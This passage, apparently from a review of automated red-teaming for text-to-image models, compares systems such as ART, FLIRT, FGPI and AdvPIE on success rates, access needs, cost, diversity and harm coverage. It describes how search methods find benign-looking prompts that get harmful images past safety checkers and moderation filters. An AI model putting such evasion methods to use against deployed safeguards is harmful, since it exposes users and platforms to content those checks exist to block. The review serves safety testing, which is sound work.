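| Groot: success rate | 30.3% | 52.4% | 11.0–24.3% | 22.6% |
| FLIRT: success rate | Not tested | 31.8% | 30.0–50.1% | 38.3% |
| ART: success rate | 56.3–63.3% | 50.9% | 21.3–45.1% | 40.1% |

Groot's two pass rates, 43.7% and 95.7%, each come from a set of 231 prompts. The prompts probably differed, because ART's team reused those printed in the Groot paper, while Xu and colleagues reran the method from its seeds. The text judges also matter, since Llama Guard 2 alone flagged 101 of the 231 prompts in ART's test, including 30 of the 33 about hate.

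FLIRT changed even more between papers. Xu and colleagues gave it four safe seed prompts per category, and nearly half of the prompts it generated still failed the text check. Ma and colleagues replaced its scoring rule with AdvPIE's, which rewards harmless wording, and its prompt-writing model with AdvPIE's 7-billion-parameter VLM. After these changes, FLIRT beat ART on all four open models. ART stayed slightly ahead on the commercial service, where a prompt counted as safe if the service accepted it.

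The average also hides differences between categories. Ma and colleagues tested 11 kinds of harm, but ART's training covered only seven of them. On the safety-trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, FLIRT led ART by 30.0% to 21.4% overall, but by only 24.2% to 23.3% in those seven categories. Nearly all of its lead came from the other four: deception, politics, public health and spam. On the commercial service, ART led by 43.6% to 35.4% in the seven categories it was trained for, a clear lead that barely shows in the overall average.

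A stricter test can eliminate the differences. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran ART's original models against FLUX.2-klein, protected by OpenAI's moderation at a strict setting, and human reviewers confirmed none of the resulting images as violations.

Both of FGPI's comparison tables list more successes from safe prompts than successes overall for the multi-turn version, which is impossible. The two figures appear to be swapped, because the multi-turn counts by category add up to the figure printed for safe prompts (428 in one table and 185 in the other), while the single-turn counts add up to the overall total. The correct figures for safe prompts would then be 424 of 560 and 181 of 231. The swap changes the rates by less than two percentage points.

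### Missing error bars

The main comparisons in the ART, FGPI and AdvPIE papers have no error bars. Mehrabi and colleagues averaged FLIRT's main results over three seed sets, so those figures depend less on any one set.

Small samples account for part of the uncertainty. FGPI's 6 successes in 20 trials for sexual content on DALL·E 3 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Large samples can mislead as well if the prompts depend on each other. When *m* prompts come from the same run and have a correlation of *ρ*, a total of *n* prompts is worth only about

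*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. ART's 1,785 prompts per model come from 35 runs of 51. With a correlation of just 0.1, they would be worth about 300, and the standard error of its success rate would rise from 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points. The seven-point gap between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL would then be less than two standard errors instead of about four. The actual correlation is unknown, but the researchers could estimate it from the runs they already have by reporting the success rate of each one.

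More runs would not correct a biased judge. If Q16 flags five times too many pictures from a generator, a larger sample makes the estimated success rate more precise but leaves it inflated. To address this, Kharlapenko and colleagues have people review the successes behind their main results. In categories where they rely on the automated judge, they adjust the success rate for its measured precision.

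## Access to the model, cost and extension to new targets

Besides success rates, the papers compare what a tester needs to run each system. *ART* makes this comparison most explicitly, in a table that rates six sources of prompts on six properties.

| Source of prompts | Model-independent | Adapts to categories | Safe prompts | Continuous generation | Diversity | Expandability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
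| Ordinary captions | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| FLIRT | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Groot | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| MMA-Diffusion | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Curiosity-driven writer | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ART | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Model-independent" means the method needs no access to the target model's internals, and "expandability" means it can adapt to new models and benchmarks. The category and diversity columns describe what a test finds rather than the requirements for running it.

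The yes-or-no entries in the safe-prompt column don't show how many prompts passed safety checks. FLIRT is marked "No", but 93% of its prompts for unguarded Stable Diffusion passed a toxicity check when its low-toxicity term was switched on. Groot is marked "Yes", although only 43.7% of its prompts passed ART's own text judges.

The column on continuous generation is harder to defend. Li and colleagues say that all the earlier methods modify a supplied prompt, but this is true only of some, such as Groot and MMA-Diffusion. FLIRT writes 1,000 prompts in a run from four examples, and a trained curiosity-driven writer can produce prompts indefinitely. Li and colleagues drew 255 prompts at random from such a writer for their own comparison.

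### Access to the target

*ART* calls FLIRT, MMA-Diffusion and the curiosity-driven writer model-dependent on the grounds that they need gradients from the target, directly or indirectly. This is correct for MMA-Diffusion but wrong for FLIRT. Mehrabi and colleagues' loop uses only classifier scores for finished pictures and changes no model's weights, so it computes no gradients. Ma and colleagues also classify FLIRT as a black-box method.

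The curiosity-driven writer doesn't need the target's gradients either, because its reward depends only on the finished images. But it is trained for one generator and one judge, so moving it to a new target takes a lot of retraining.

Black-box access also varies. ART and FGPI ran the open models without safety checkers and with a negative prompt the testers chose, which only someone who controls the installation can do. On a commercial service, a tester has to accept whatever checks the company applies, though the company may offer some choice. Kharlapenko and colleagues found two moderation settings for OpenAI's GPT-Image models, one much more permissive than the other, so a score for these models means little unless the paper names the setting. They left out Midjourney because it has no public API suitable for controlled tests.

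Services also refuse requests. AdvPIE counts a refusal as a failed round and continues, so it gets some feedback even when the service returns no image. ART's image reader, however, needs an image to comment on.

### Access to the writer

The newer systems differ most in the access they need to the writer, which has no column in *ART*'s table. FLIRT only needs to give its writer some examples and read the reply. ART, FGPI and the curiosity-driven method need the writer's weights because they train it. AdvPIE trains nothing, but it changes the scores of all possible next tokens as the writer composes a prompt. A service that returns only finished text can't support this, so the tester has to run an open model.

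AdvPIE therefore needs only black-box access to the target, but it needs more than that to the writer. It is "training-free", as described, but a tester can't simply use the most capable model on the market as the writer.

The most capable commercial models may refuse to write red-teaming prompts, even for a method that needs only text from the model that writes the prompts. Ma and colleagues report that GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 refused, which kept them from testing AdvPIE with a stronger writer. Developers of commercial models could presumably lift such refusals for their own tests, an option outside researchers don't have.

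### Moving to a new target

ART's two trained models have been used against several image generators without retraining for each one. *ART* states that they work with different generators "without any modification", and its experiments used the same pair throughout. Ma and colleagues also ran the released models, unmodified, against four open generators and a commercial service. They write that ART requires "model-specific finetuning", but both papers contradict this if it means training for each target. They are right that ART needs a large data collection, but its developers have already done that work.

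Li and colleagues tested how well ART transfers to a new generator by running it on FLUX.1-dev, which comes from a different company and was not used in ART's training. They compared ART with 255 random prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, using the same judges and five pictures per safe prompt. The last row covers ART's sexual category alone and helps to interpret the result.

| Source of prompts | Prompts | Passed the text judges | Successes among safe prompts | Successes among all prompts |
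|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Nibbler | 255 | 77.3% | 61.4% | 47.5% |
| ART, all seven categories | 1,785 | 88.4% | 72.7% | 64.3% |
| ART, sexual category only | 255 | 81.2% | 65.2% | 52.9% |

ART's overall rate is slightly higher on the unfamiliar generator than on any of the three Stable Diffusion models, so its agents remained effective there.

Li and colleagues also conclude that ART generalizes better than Nibbler, but the evidence for this is weaker. ART wrote its prompts using feedback from FLUX's images, whereas Nibbler's participants wrote theirs while looking at images from other models. The test therefore compares a search run on FLUX itself with a fixed list of prompts.

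The mix of harms differs too. Stable Diffusion's checker, which looks for sexual content, flagged about 10% of the pictures from Nibbler's safe prompts. It flagged the same share in ART's sexual category and only 2% to 5% in the other six. The Nibbler sample therefore probably leans heavily towards sexual content, ART's weakest category on FLUX. When only that category is compared with the Nibbler sample, ART's lead shrinks to 135 successes against 121. If the prompts were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

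Xu and colleagues similarly reused FGPI, running one fine-tuned VLM against five open generators and DALL·E 3. *ART* rates Groot and FLIRT as not expandable, but Ma and colleagues later ran Groot and a modified FLIRT on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-schnell, neither of which existed when Mehrabi and colleagues built FLIRT.

Gradient methods are less portable. In their AutoPrompt paper, Liu and colleagues compare three earlier search methods on older Stable Diffusion models and say that nobody has adapted them to the newer architectures.

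### Reuse and effectiveness

A system can run on a new target without changes and still find no violations. Kharlapenko and colleagues showed this by keeping the same generator, FLUX.2-klein, and changing only how strictly a moderation filter screened its pictures for sexual content. They trained a curiosity-driven writer behind the lenient filter, using their calibrated judge for the reward. 13.0% of the writer's attempts produced a violation behind that filter, compared with none behind the strict one. The violation rate for their reconstruction of FGPI also fell to zero behind the strict filter.

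Training behind the strict filter from the start didn't help either. Both writers again scored zero, because successes were so rare that they had almost nothing to learn from. Training a writer to attack a hard target can therefore fail whether it is trained on that target or on an easier one.

These results cover only one kind of harm, nudity, and the FGPI version was a reconstruction. But they agree with the failure of ART's original models on the same strict setup. They also suggest that *ART*'s idea of a new model is too narrow, because tightening a filter may create a new target for a red-team system even though the generator stays the same.

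One response is to train a separate prompt-writing model for each target, as RPG-RT does. On DALL·E 3, replacing RPG-RT's original reward with the calibrated judge raised the share of confirmed pictures from 0.3% to 1.7%. Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute even this result to the quality of the human-written seeds. RPG-RT's successful prompts mostly recombined pieces of those seeds, and the successes disappeared when they substituted simpler seeds.

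### Changing the judge

Any tester can give a finished set of images to a new judge, so extensibility depends on whether the judge also affects the search.

Li and colleagues are right that a developer can freely add or replace judges in ART, except when a new judge covers a harm that the classifiers behind ART's training data ignore. To make ART look for that harm, the developer would have to collect new examples and retrain it.

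FLIRT needs only a score from its judge, so Mehrabi and colleagues could test language models by switching to a text classifier, without changing the feedback loop.

FGPI's VLM takes the judges' labels as part of its input. A new judge's labels could replace them if they are also "safe" or "unsafe". But the VLM was trained on examples sorted by the old judges, so it may keep steering towards pictures that those judges would flag. In the reconstruction by Kharlapenko and colleagues, the gain from a better judge came from using it during training.

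AdvPIE needs more detailed feedback from its judge than the other methods do, because its search uses written reasons as well as labels and scores. A simple detector such as NudeNet can't give reasons. Ma and colleagues used Gemma to guide every search, so they didn't test how well AdvPIE works when a different model guides it.

A curiosity-driven writer has to be retrained from scratch, because its reward is the judge's score. Retraining can be worthwhile, as Kharlapenko and colleagues' writer found no violations behind the lenient filter until they retrained it with the calibrated judge.

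### Changing the agent

*ART*'s claim to expandability rests mainly on LoRA, the method that stores what a model has learned as a small correction to its weights. Li and colleagues expect ART's corrections to work together with others that people train later on new data. In the simplest case, a tester would add two corrections to the same grid of weights:

*W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂

Adding a second correction is easy, but the combined model may not have both skills, because each correction was learned without the other. *ART* reports no experiment with a second correction. Each correction also fits only the model it was made for. A tester who wants a newer image reader has to fine-tune it and, strictly speaking, retrain the writer as well, since the image reader's advice is part of the writer's training data.

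FLIRT has better evidence of expandability, despite its "No" in the table. Mehrabi and colleagues replaced GPT-Neo with two other language models, BLOOM and the larger Falcon, which has 7 billion parameters. With the same seeds and scoring rule, GPT-Neo produced unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion without safeguards 93.2% of the time, BLOOM 85.5% and Falcon 82.2%. The order reversed against the strongest safeguard, where GPT-Neo succeeded 36.2% of the time, BLOOM 38.0% and Falcon 77.1%.

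Falcon's score is less certain because only 34% of its prompts in that run were unique, and each figure comes from a single set of seeds. Still, the differences are large enough to show that swapping the writer, though easy, affects the results. A developer using GPT-Neo would conclude that the safeguard stops most attempts, while one using Falcon would conclude that it stops few. Anyone who upgrades the writer would need to rerun the old targets before comparing new scores with old ones.

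AdvPIE should work with another open VLM as its writer, because it scales its changes to the range of the model's token scores, but Ma and colleagues report results only with LLaVA. FGPI requires another round of fine-tuning for a new agent. Xu and colleagues say their code and dataset are public, but Kharlapenko and colleagues found neither in usable form, so a tester may also have to rebuild the training conversations.

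### What a test costs

Training ART took 22 hours on four GPUs, or 88 GPU-hours, and training FGPI took about 6 GPU-hours. Neither figure includes preparing the training data.

Once trained, ART takes about 20 seconds per round, including generating the picture, so the 35 runs for one target take a little under 10 hours. Scoring added 7,815 pictures for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which would take another 11 hours at five seconds each. The first target would take about 43 hours in all. Each later target would take about 21 hours, half of which would be for scoring.

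AdvPIE skips the training. Its rounds also take about 20 seconds, but Ma and colleagues exclude the time needed to generate three pictures per round. If each picture took five seconds, a round would last 35 seconds and give one fully scored prompt. The same assumption gives about 42 seconds for ART. The teams used different graphics cards, so this small gap is weak evidence of which system is faster. AdvPIE saves the 22 hours of training at the start, which matters less as a developer tests more models.

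Liu and colleagues make the boldest claim about speed, that AutoPrompt generates prompts "nearly three orders of magnitude faster" than the methods they compared it with. Those methods start a new search for every prompt, whereas AutoPrompt trains a writer once, which then produces prompts directly. The paper's supplement gives average times for tests on nudity, with 200 test prompts for each target. The last column extends the figures to 2,000 prompts, assuming that writing time grows in proportion.

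| Method | Training | Time for 200 prompts | Total for 200 | Total for 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | None | 27.5 hours | 27.5 hours | 275 hours |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | None | 33.0 hours | 33.0 hours | 330 hours |
| Prompting4Debugging | None | 76.5 hours | 76.5 hours | 765 hours |
| AutoPrompt | 13.5 hours | 41 seconds | 13.5 hours | 13.6 hours |

The claim holds only if it excludes training time. With training included, AutoPrompt becomes faster than the fastest competing method after about 100 prompts. It was two to six times as fast as the competing methods for 200 prompts, and would be 20 to 56 times as fast for 2,000.

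The 41 seconds almost certainly exclude image generation. The evaluation needed three images per prompt, and 600 images at five seconds each take 50 minutes. A developer who has to look at the results still has to wait for the images, even if the prompts are generated quickly.

Training also has to be repeated more often than for ART. Liu and colleagues trained a writer for each target and each kind of harm. When they used the nudity and violence writers on three other harms, success rates were 8% to 31%, compared with 25% to 38% for writers trained on those harms. Training writers for seven categories on one target would take about 95 hours if each took as long as nudity. They say newer generators need no extra adaptation, but they support this with example pictures rather than success rates. Their comparison leaves out ART and FLIRT, so the thousandfold figure doesn't apply to those methods.

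For a commercial service, the number of requests matters more than training time, since the company may charge for each one. Kharlapenko and colleagues count requests for their own system, RISE, which used a budget of 4,000 per service to search for prompts that produce nudity. People confirmed violations from 13.3% of its final-stage prompts on DALL·E 3, 9.5% on Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on GPT-Image-2. Over both stages, RISE found roughly one confirmed prompt for every 36, 42 and 138 requests, respectively. ART needed about ten images per success on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but that model had no safeguards, and a flag from one classifier counted as a success.

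### The table corrected

The next table lists what each system requires, in place of *ART*'s columns on model independence and expandability. "Rerun" means the tester can start a new search without retraining. An asterisk marks an entry on which the papers conflict, where the table gives the better-supported claim.

| System | Access to the target | Access to the writer | New target | New judge | New agent |
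|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIRT | Black-box* | Text only | Rerun* | Swap in another classifier* | Swap in another language model* |
| Groot | Black-box | Text only | Rerun, from harmful seeds* | Score the results again | Swap in another language model* |
| MMA-Diffusion | White-box | No separate writer | Search again with the new weights | Score the results again | No separate agent |
| Curiosity-driven writer | Black-box* | Weights | Usually retrain | Retrain | Retrain |
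| ART | Black-box | Weights, for training | Rerun* | Score the results again | Retrain, up to 22 hours |
| FGPI | Black-box | Weights, for training | Rerun | Swap in, perhaps retrain | Retrain, about 3 hours if the data are available* |
| AdvPIE | Black-box | Scores of all possible tokens | Rerun | Swap in a VLM that gives scores and reasons | Swap in another open VLM, untested |

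## Diversity of findings and coverage of harms

Red-team papers report how diverse their prompts are, because a hundred successful prompts that all lead to the same picture are little more useful than one. Most papers also sort their results by category of harm. Diversity scores and per-category results can both make a search look broader than it was.

### Four measures of diversity

Mehrabi and colleagues report the share of FLIRT's prompts that are unique. This share measures exact repetition but can miss near copies, because changing one word may be enough to make a prompt unique.

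One minus SelfBLEU measures variety in wording. It uses the same score for shared word sequences as the novelty reward in curiosity-driven training, averaged over all prompts in a set. A set of identical prompts scores close to 0, and a set with no shared phrases scores close to 1.

This measure ignores meaning, so synonyms and nonsense both raise the score. *GenBreak* reports that its writer began to abuse punctuation after long training because this increased its diversity reward, and the gibberish detector missed it. In the same paper, MMA-Diffusion had the highest wording scores of any method (0.94 to 0.95), though its prompts were often random mixtures of words and symbols.

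Embedding distance compares meanings, using the embedding φ(*x*) of each prompt *x*. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* prompts, *GenBreak*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, uses

diversity = 1 − (1 / *n*²) × the sum of cos(φ(*x*ᵢ), φ(*x*ⱼ)) over all *i* and *j*

Image diversity applies the same formula to image embeddings from DreamSim, a model that measures how similar two images look. The score can be high for a photograph and a painting of the same harm, and low for pictures of different harms that share a style.

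### Three prompts, one picture

Suppose umbrellas are forbidden and the writer produces these three prompts:

- people walking to work on a rainy morning
- commuters hurrying through heavy showers
- wet pavement and an office crowd at dawn

The prompts share no words, but the target model draws almost the same street full of umbrellas for each one. If every pair of prompts has a similarity of 0.6 in meaning and every pair of pictures has a similarity of 0.95, the scores are as follows.

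| Measure | These three prompts | Three unrelated prompts and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unique prompts | 100% | 100% |
| One minus SelfBLEU | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Embedding distance | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Image diversity | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The maximum in the last two rows is 0.67 because the formula also compares each item with itself. This makes little difference in large sets.

*GenBreak* reports a similar case on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, where a curiosity-driven writer tested for nudity had diversity scores of 0.75 for wording and 0.76 for meaning, but only 0.30 for images. A reward-trained writer without novelty terms showed the opposite pattern when tested for hate on Stable Diffusion 2.1, scoring 0.01 for wording and 0.03 for meaning, but 0.66 for images. If a prompt leaves much of the scene open, changing the random seed can produce many different pictures.

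The scale of the last two measures is also hard to interpret. Suppose a set contains *k* equally common scenes, with a similarity of 1 within each scene and 0 between scenes. The score is 1 − 1/*k*, which gives 0.5 for two scenes, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. Rare scenes barely change the score. If 990 of 1,000 prompts describe one scene and the other ten each describe a different one, the set contains 11 scenes but scores only 0.02. A developer looking for failures to repair would learn more from the number of different scenes, although someone would have to decide which pictures show the same failure.

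### ART against a curiosity-driven writer

*ART* reports higher wording and embedding scores than a curiosity-driven writer in all seven of its categories. The chart showing these scores doesn't give exact values.

Part of this variety comes from the sampling settings. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 3.5 for the writer and 3.0 for the image reader, and they penalized repeated words. They don't report a comparison with the curiosity-driven writer at equal temperatures, so the chart doesn't show how much of the variety comes from the two-model design and how much from random sampling. AdvPIE's writer also runs at 3.0, so the same caution would apply to a comparison with that system.

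*GenBreak* later measured both methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1, this time including the images. The harm score in the last column is the average rating from two or three image classifiers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Harm | Method | Wording | Meaning | Images | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Curiosity-driven | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Nudity | ART | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
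| Violence | Curiosity-driven | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Violence | ART | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Hate | Curiosity-driven | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Hate | ART | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.05 |

In this test, ART's prompts are still more varied in meaning than those of the curiosity-driven writers, but less varied in wording, which reverses the wording result in ART's own paper. The curiosity-driven writers rewrote a large set of seed prompts and were trained separately for each harm, which may have made their wording more varied.

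ART leads on image diversity, but its average harm scores, shown in the last column, are close to zero, so that diversity is mostly among harmless pictures. Ordinary photo captions would probably also score well on diversity, since they cover subjects from kitchens to airports. For red-teaming, the useful measure is diversity among successful attacks. The formulas in *GenBreak* allow a tester to include only pictures above a chosen harm score, but the published tables include all of them.

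### FGPI against its seeds

Xu and colleagues measured only FGPI's successful prompts, comparing those that succeeded on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the 560 Lexica seeds. FGPI's prompts had higher wording scores than the seeds, and excluding seeds from the successful set made little difference.

With seeds, however, more than a third of the successful prompts appear to be seeds that worked unchanged, so their variety comes from Lexica's users. The sets also differ in size, with 80 seeds but only 49 to 77 successes in each category. A smaller set tends to have a lower SelfBLEU because each prompt has fewer others to overlap with.

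Xu and colleagues measured only variation in wording, so their result doesn't show whether the images varied. Prompts with different wording can rely on the same weakness in the generator. In their tally of strategies, the VLM gave the same strategy for nearly 60% of 500 successful prompts, which is some reason to doubt that the images varied.

### Seven categories or eleven

ART and FGPI use the seven categories from I2P. The table shows how much material each system has for each category. Some prompts and conversations belong to several categories.

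| Category | Keywords in ART | Prompts collected for ART | FGPI training conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 8 | 1,842 | 661 |
| Harassment | 10 | 1,593 | 640 |
| Violence | 9 | 2,020 | 1,186 |
| Self-harm | 10 | 2,114 | 654 |
| Sexual | 19 | 1,075 | 902 |
| Shocking | 11 | 3,679 | 956 |
| Illegal activity | 14 | 3,284 | 1,322 |

The definitions of the four harm categories that Ma and colleagues added for AdvPIE (deception, politics, public health and spam) capture harm less well than the category names suggest. Deception covers major conspiracy theories and geopolitical misinformation, so it wouldn't clearly include a forged medical record. The political category covers anything that may influence a political process, and its examples include voting and flags, so an ordinary picture of a polling station could count as harmful.

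Keywords also limit what a search covers. ART's eight keywords for hate include racism, misogyny, Islamophobia and anti-Semitism, but none refers specifically to caste or disability, though a writer model might still happen on hateful pictures about them under the general keyword "discrimination". Some keywords are also questionable, such as "sexual orientation" in the sexual category. Sexual orientation is not a harm, and including it could lead a tester to treat pictures of gay couples as failures.

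Even a listed keyword may go untested. Li and colleagues report that violence and illegal activity were easy to trigger with pictures of guns, wars and ruins. The keywords for illegal activity also include extortion, smuggling and wildlife trafficking, but the category could reach a high success rate through guns alone. The paper gives results by category, not by keyword, so readers can't tell whether the other keywords were tested.

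Successes can also fall outside the category being tested. Some of ART's successes for harassment were related to violence and illegal activity. AdvPIE's public-health run that drifted into bloody surgery belongs mostly under shocking content. The success rule requires only that the judge finds the picture unsafe, so a gory picture can raise the public-health score without providing any evidence about bad medical advice.

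### Harms the judge cannot recognize

A harmful image counts as a success only if the judge flags it. On the commercial Stable Diffusion service, 54.6% of AdvPIE's prompts about illegal activity and 47.5% of its political prompts succeeded when Gemma was the judge. With LLaVA Guard, the rates were 44% and 50%. With SafeSearch, which has a narrower scope, both were zero. A tester using only SafeSearch would have concluded that the service had no failures in either category, even though the search for failures explicitly covered both.

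ART has a milder version of this problem. Its multi-head detector has separate outputs for sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images, according to *GenBreak*, but none for harassment, self-harm or illegal activity. Those three categories depend more on broad judges such as Q16, whose label of "inappropriate" doesn't specify the type of harm.

### Biases in ART's own data

Li and colleagues examined their Lexica data and ART's output and found that several categories were associated with particular groups. Prompts for hate tended to mention specific countries and religions. Most prompts for violence and illegal activity concerned specific races, and prompts for harassment often mentioned certain celebrities. The paper withholds the names of these groups and people and gives no counts.

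The biases affect what the test can find. If most prompts about crime involve one race, the success rate for illegal activity partly measures how readily the generator associates that race with crime. That association is worth knowing about, but it is a different failure from generating an image of a burglary. A developer who fixed only the association might see the score improve while other images of crime remained just as easy to produce.

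Li and colleagues recognize that biased prompts can expose real failures but can also hide deeper ones, because they succeed easily. One remedy would be to replace the group in each successful prompt with several others and generate the images again. Harmful images from only one version would be evidence of bias, while harmful images from every version would mean the problem lay in the rest of the scene.

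### How instructions change the results

The instructions given to a red-team system can also influence its results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models, not image generators, as targets. It reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied in 13 ways, including length, examples and whether they defined the harm.

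Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, for example, the broadest version named only that category, the middle version named loss of life, and the most specific version added one particular method. One language model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers tried every attack on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. After they removed failed responses, 20,812 remained. The table gives the success rates.

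| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Middle | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More detail lowered the success rate for two harms but not consistently for the third. Instructions with examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded less often than those that didn't (15.1% versus 18.7%). Short and long instructions both did better than medium-length ones.

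The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than the results for level of detail. The researchers varied the level of detail within each exercise, but the presence of examples and definitions varied only between the five original exercises, so any other difference between those exercises could have caused the gap.

Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm typically multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. If the success rate were 17%, changing the harm would raise it to about 20%, and changing the model would raise it to about 21%. These estimates are rough because they come from only three harms and five models.

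They conclude that "Coverage is largely a design decision, not a discovery". Their main measurements support a narrower claim, since they show how often attacks succeeded, not how many different harms the attacks revealed. Still, a search provides little evidence about a harm that its instructions steer it away from. In ART, the category and keywords steer the search, and both models receive the same full keyword list in every round. A similar experiment could run ART with only the category name, the full keyword list, or one keyword at a time. *ART* does not report such a test.

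### Stereotypes and local offense

ART lists "stereotyping" as one of its keywords for hate, but it counts a prompt as successful if a single picture is harmful, as do FGPI and AdvPIE. This rule is poorly suited to finding stereotypes because it can't detect a pattern that appears only across many pictures. For example, a hundred pictures of doctors with no women among them would show a bias, even though each picture would pass as safe.

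People also distinguish stereotypes from offense. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), groups from several countries rated generated pictures of their own cultures. The Swiss group found stereotypes in every picture but considered none of them demeaning. Nigerian participants found demeaning content in 3% of theirs. A judge that labels pictures only safe or unsafe would have to treat all the Swiss pictures as failures or none of them. Several groups also objected to the clothing and to details from neighboring countries, which a nudity or violence detector is not designed to flag.

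*CuRe* (2025) measures offensiveness and stereotyping separately. Raters see pictures of items from their culture, score each one from 1 to 5 on both measures, and explain their scores. They judge offensiveness by their own opinion. Before rating stereotyping, they see examples, because a pilot study found that people understood the word in widely different ways. The examples make the answers easier to compare, but they may also draw attention to the kinds of stereotype the researchers had in mind.

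An automated judge would need some of the same local knowledge. AdvPIE's examples of hate content are mainly symbols from European and American history, such as the Confederate flag. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tests whether regional knowledge changes a judge's decisions. It compares a judge instructed to use only general knowledge with one that takes the role of a cultural anthropologist who knows the history, taboos and coded references of a region such as the Middle East. Both rate how strongly a prompt fits a category of harm.

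The regional judge has instructions to consider subtle and coded forms of harm. If the other judge doesn't, these instructions could raise the regional judge's scores relative to the other's, even without local knowledge. The judges also rate prompts, so they can miss an offensive detail that the generator adds by itself, such as the guitar that replaced Saraswati's veena. A judge with similar local knowledge would have to look at the image to find that detail.

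### What a new category requires

The easiest change is to give an existing system a new category name and keywords. Ma and colleagues effectively did this with ART when they ran its released models on all 11 categories. On the commercial service, ART succeeded with 43.6% of prompts in the seven categories it was trained on and 34.1% in the four new ones. AdvPIE's rates for the same two groups were 51.8% and 48.2%, so the new categories don't seem to have been much harder in general. ART's larger drop suggests that its training helps most with the harms it covers, though its models also seem to work to some extent on other harms.

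To fully support a new harm category in ART, a tester would have to choose keywords, find classifiers that recognize the harm, and repeat the data collection and fine-tuning. FGPI would need several hundred more training conversations for the new category to match its existing ones. Those conversations also depend on classifiers that can separate successes from failures.

To cover a new harm, FLIRT needs only four example prompts and a classifier for that harm. AdvPIE needs a written definition of the harm, a set of safe seed prompts and a VLM judge that recognizes it.

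The text check may also need to change. A filter for violence and sexual content will pass an open request for a fake lottery advertisement, so a search for spam would count that request as a safe prompt. Adding a category for stereotypes would require a larger change to all four systems, because the judge would have to compare many pictures from the same prompt to decide whether the prompt had succeeded.

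## What developers gain from these tests

*ART* and the AdvPIE paper by Ma and colleagues present their systems as tools for people who build image generators. Such tests could give developers failure rates for each kind of harm, written reasons for each failure, prompts to rerun on later versions, and data for repairing the model or its filters. The evidence is strongest for rerunning prompts and for repair, and weakest for the written reasons. However, the repair experiments used prompts from other sources.

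### Failure rates by category

Category rates show a developer where to look first. They are more useful when the test also records which safeguard caught each picture, as OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 does for its whole test set. In standard mode, the image check alone would have caught 87.3% of the violating pictures, and the prompt check added 8.8 percentage points. In thinking mode, the image check would have caught only 76.9%, which suggests working on that check first.

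Small samples limit what category rates can show. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 divides its results into nine categories. For extremism, the share of prompts that led to an unsafe picture the user would have seen fell from 2.56% to zero, which would fit a drop from one picture to none in a set of 39 prompts. For wrongdoing, the share rose from 2.45% to 2.86% for one new model and 3.27% for the other, which would fit six, seven and eight pictures out of 245. OpenAI found no statistically significant change in this measure for any category.

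A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% needs about 2,300 independent prompts for each version. An automated system can write that many for a single category, and *ART* lists the free choice of categories, keywords and rounds as an advantage. But prompts from the same run resemble each other, so the tester would need more than 2,300 of them.

### Written reasons

*ART* argues that developers can use its image reader's advice to build safeguards, but doesn't test whether the advice helps them repair a model faster or better. Ma and colleagues' ablation shows that written reasons can help a writer find more harmful pictures, but finding them is a different task from preventing them.

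A vision-language model's written explanation is only a guess about the cause. If the model attributes the umbrellas in a set of pictures to rain in the prompt, a developer can remove the rain and generate the pictures again with the same seeds. If the umbrellas disappear, the explanation was probably right. FGPI's tally of strategies would need the same kind of check.

In its post *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, says human labelers recorded how the model avoided a harmful picture, for example by ignoring the prompt or cropping the scene. The company used these notes to refine its fine-tuning, but the post doesn't report how much they helped.

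### Rerunning old prompts

Software developers keep regression tests for faults they have repaired, so that they notice if a fault returns. OpenAI did something similar for the image generator in GPT-4o. Outside testers attacked the system by hand. The company then converted thousands of their conversations into an automated evaluation and reran its safeguards on them. It tracked both unsafe outputs and unnecessary refusals, because a system that refused everything would get a perfect score if only unsafe outputs counted.

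A developer can save prompts from an automated search and run them again before a release, along with a new search and a set of ordinary requests. The generator would have the same filters and settings that users will get. The ordinary requests show whether the safeguards have started to block harmless pictures. People should review a sample of the results, because the automatic judges make mistakes.

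Suppose umbrellas are forbidden and a search on the old version finds 200 successful prompts in 1,000 attempts. The developer retrains the model, reruns those 200 prompts on both versions with new random seeds, and runs a fresh search on the new version. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 200 saved prompts, new seeds | 150 unsafe (75%) | 40 unsafe (20%) |
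| Fresh search, 1,000 prompts | 200 unsafe (20%) | 160 unsafe (16%) |

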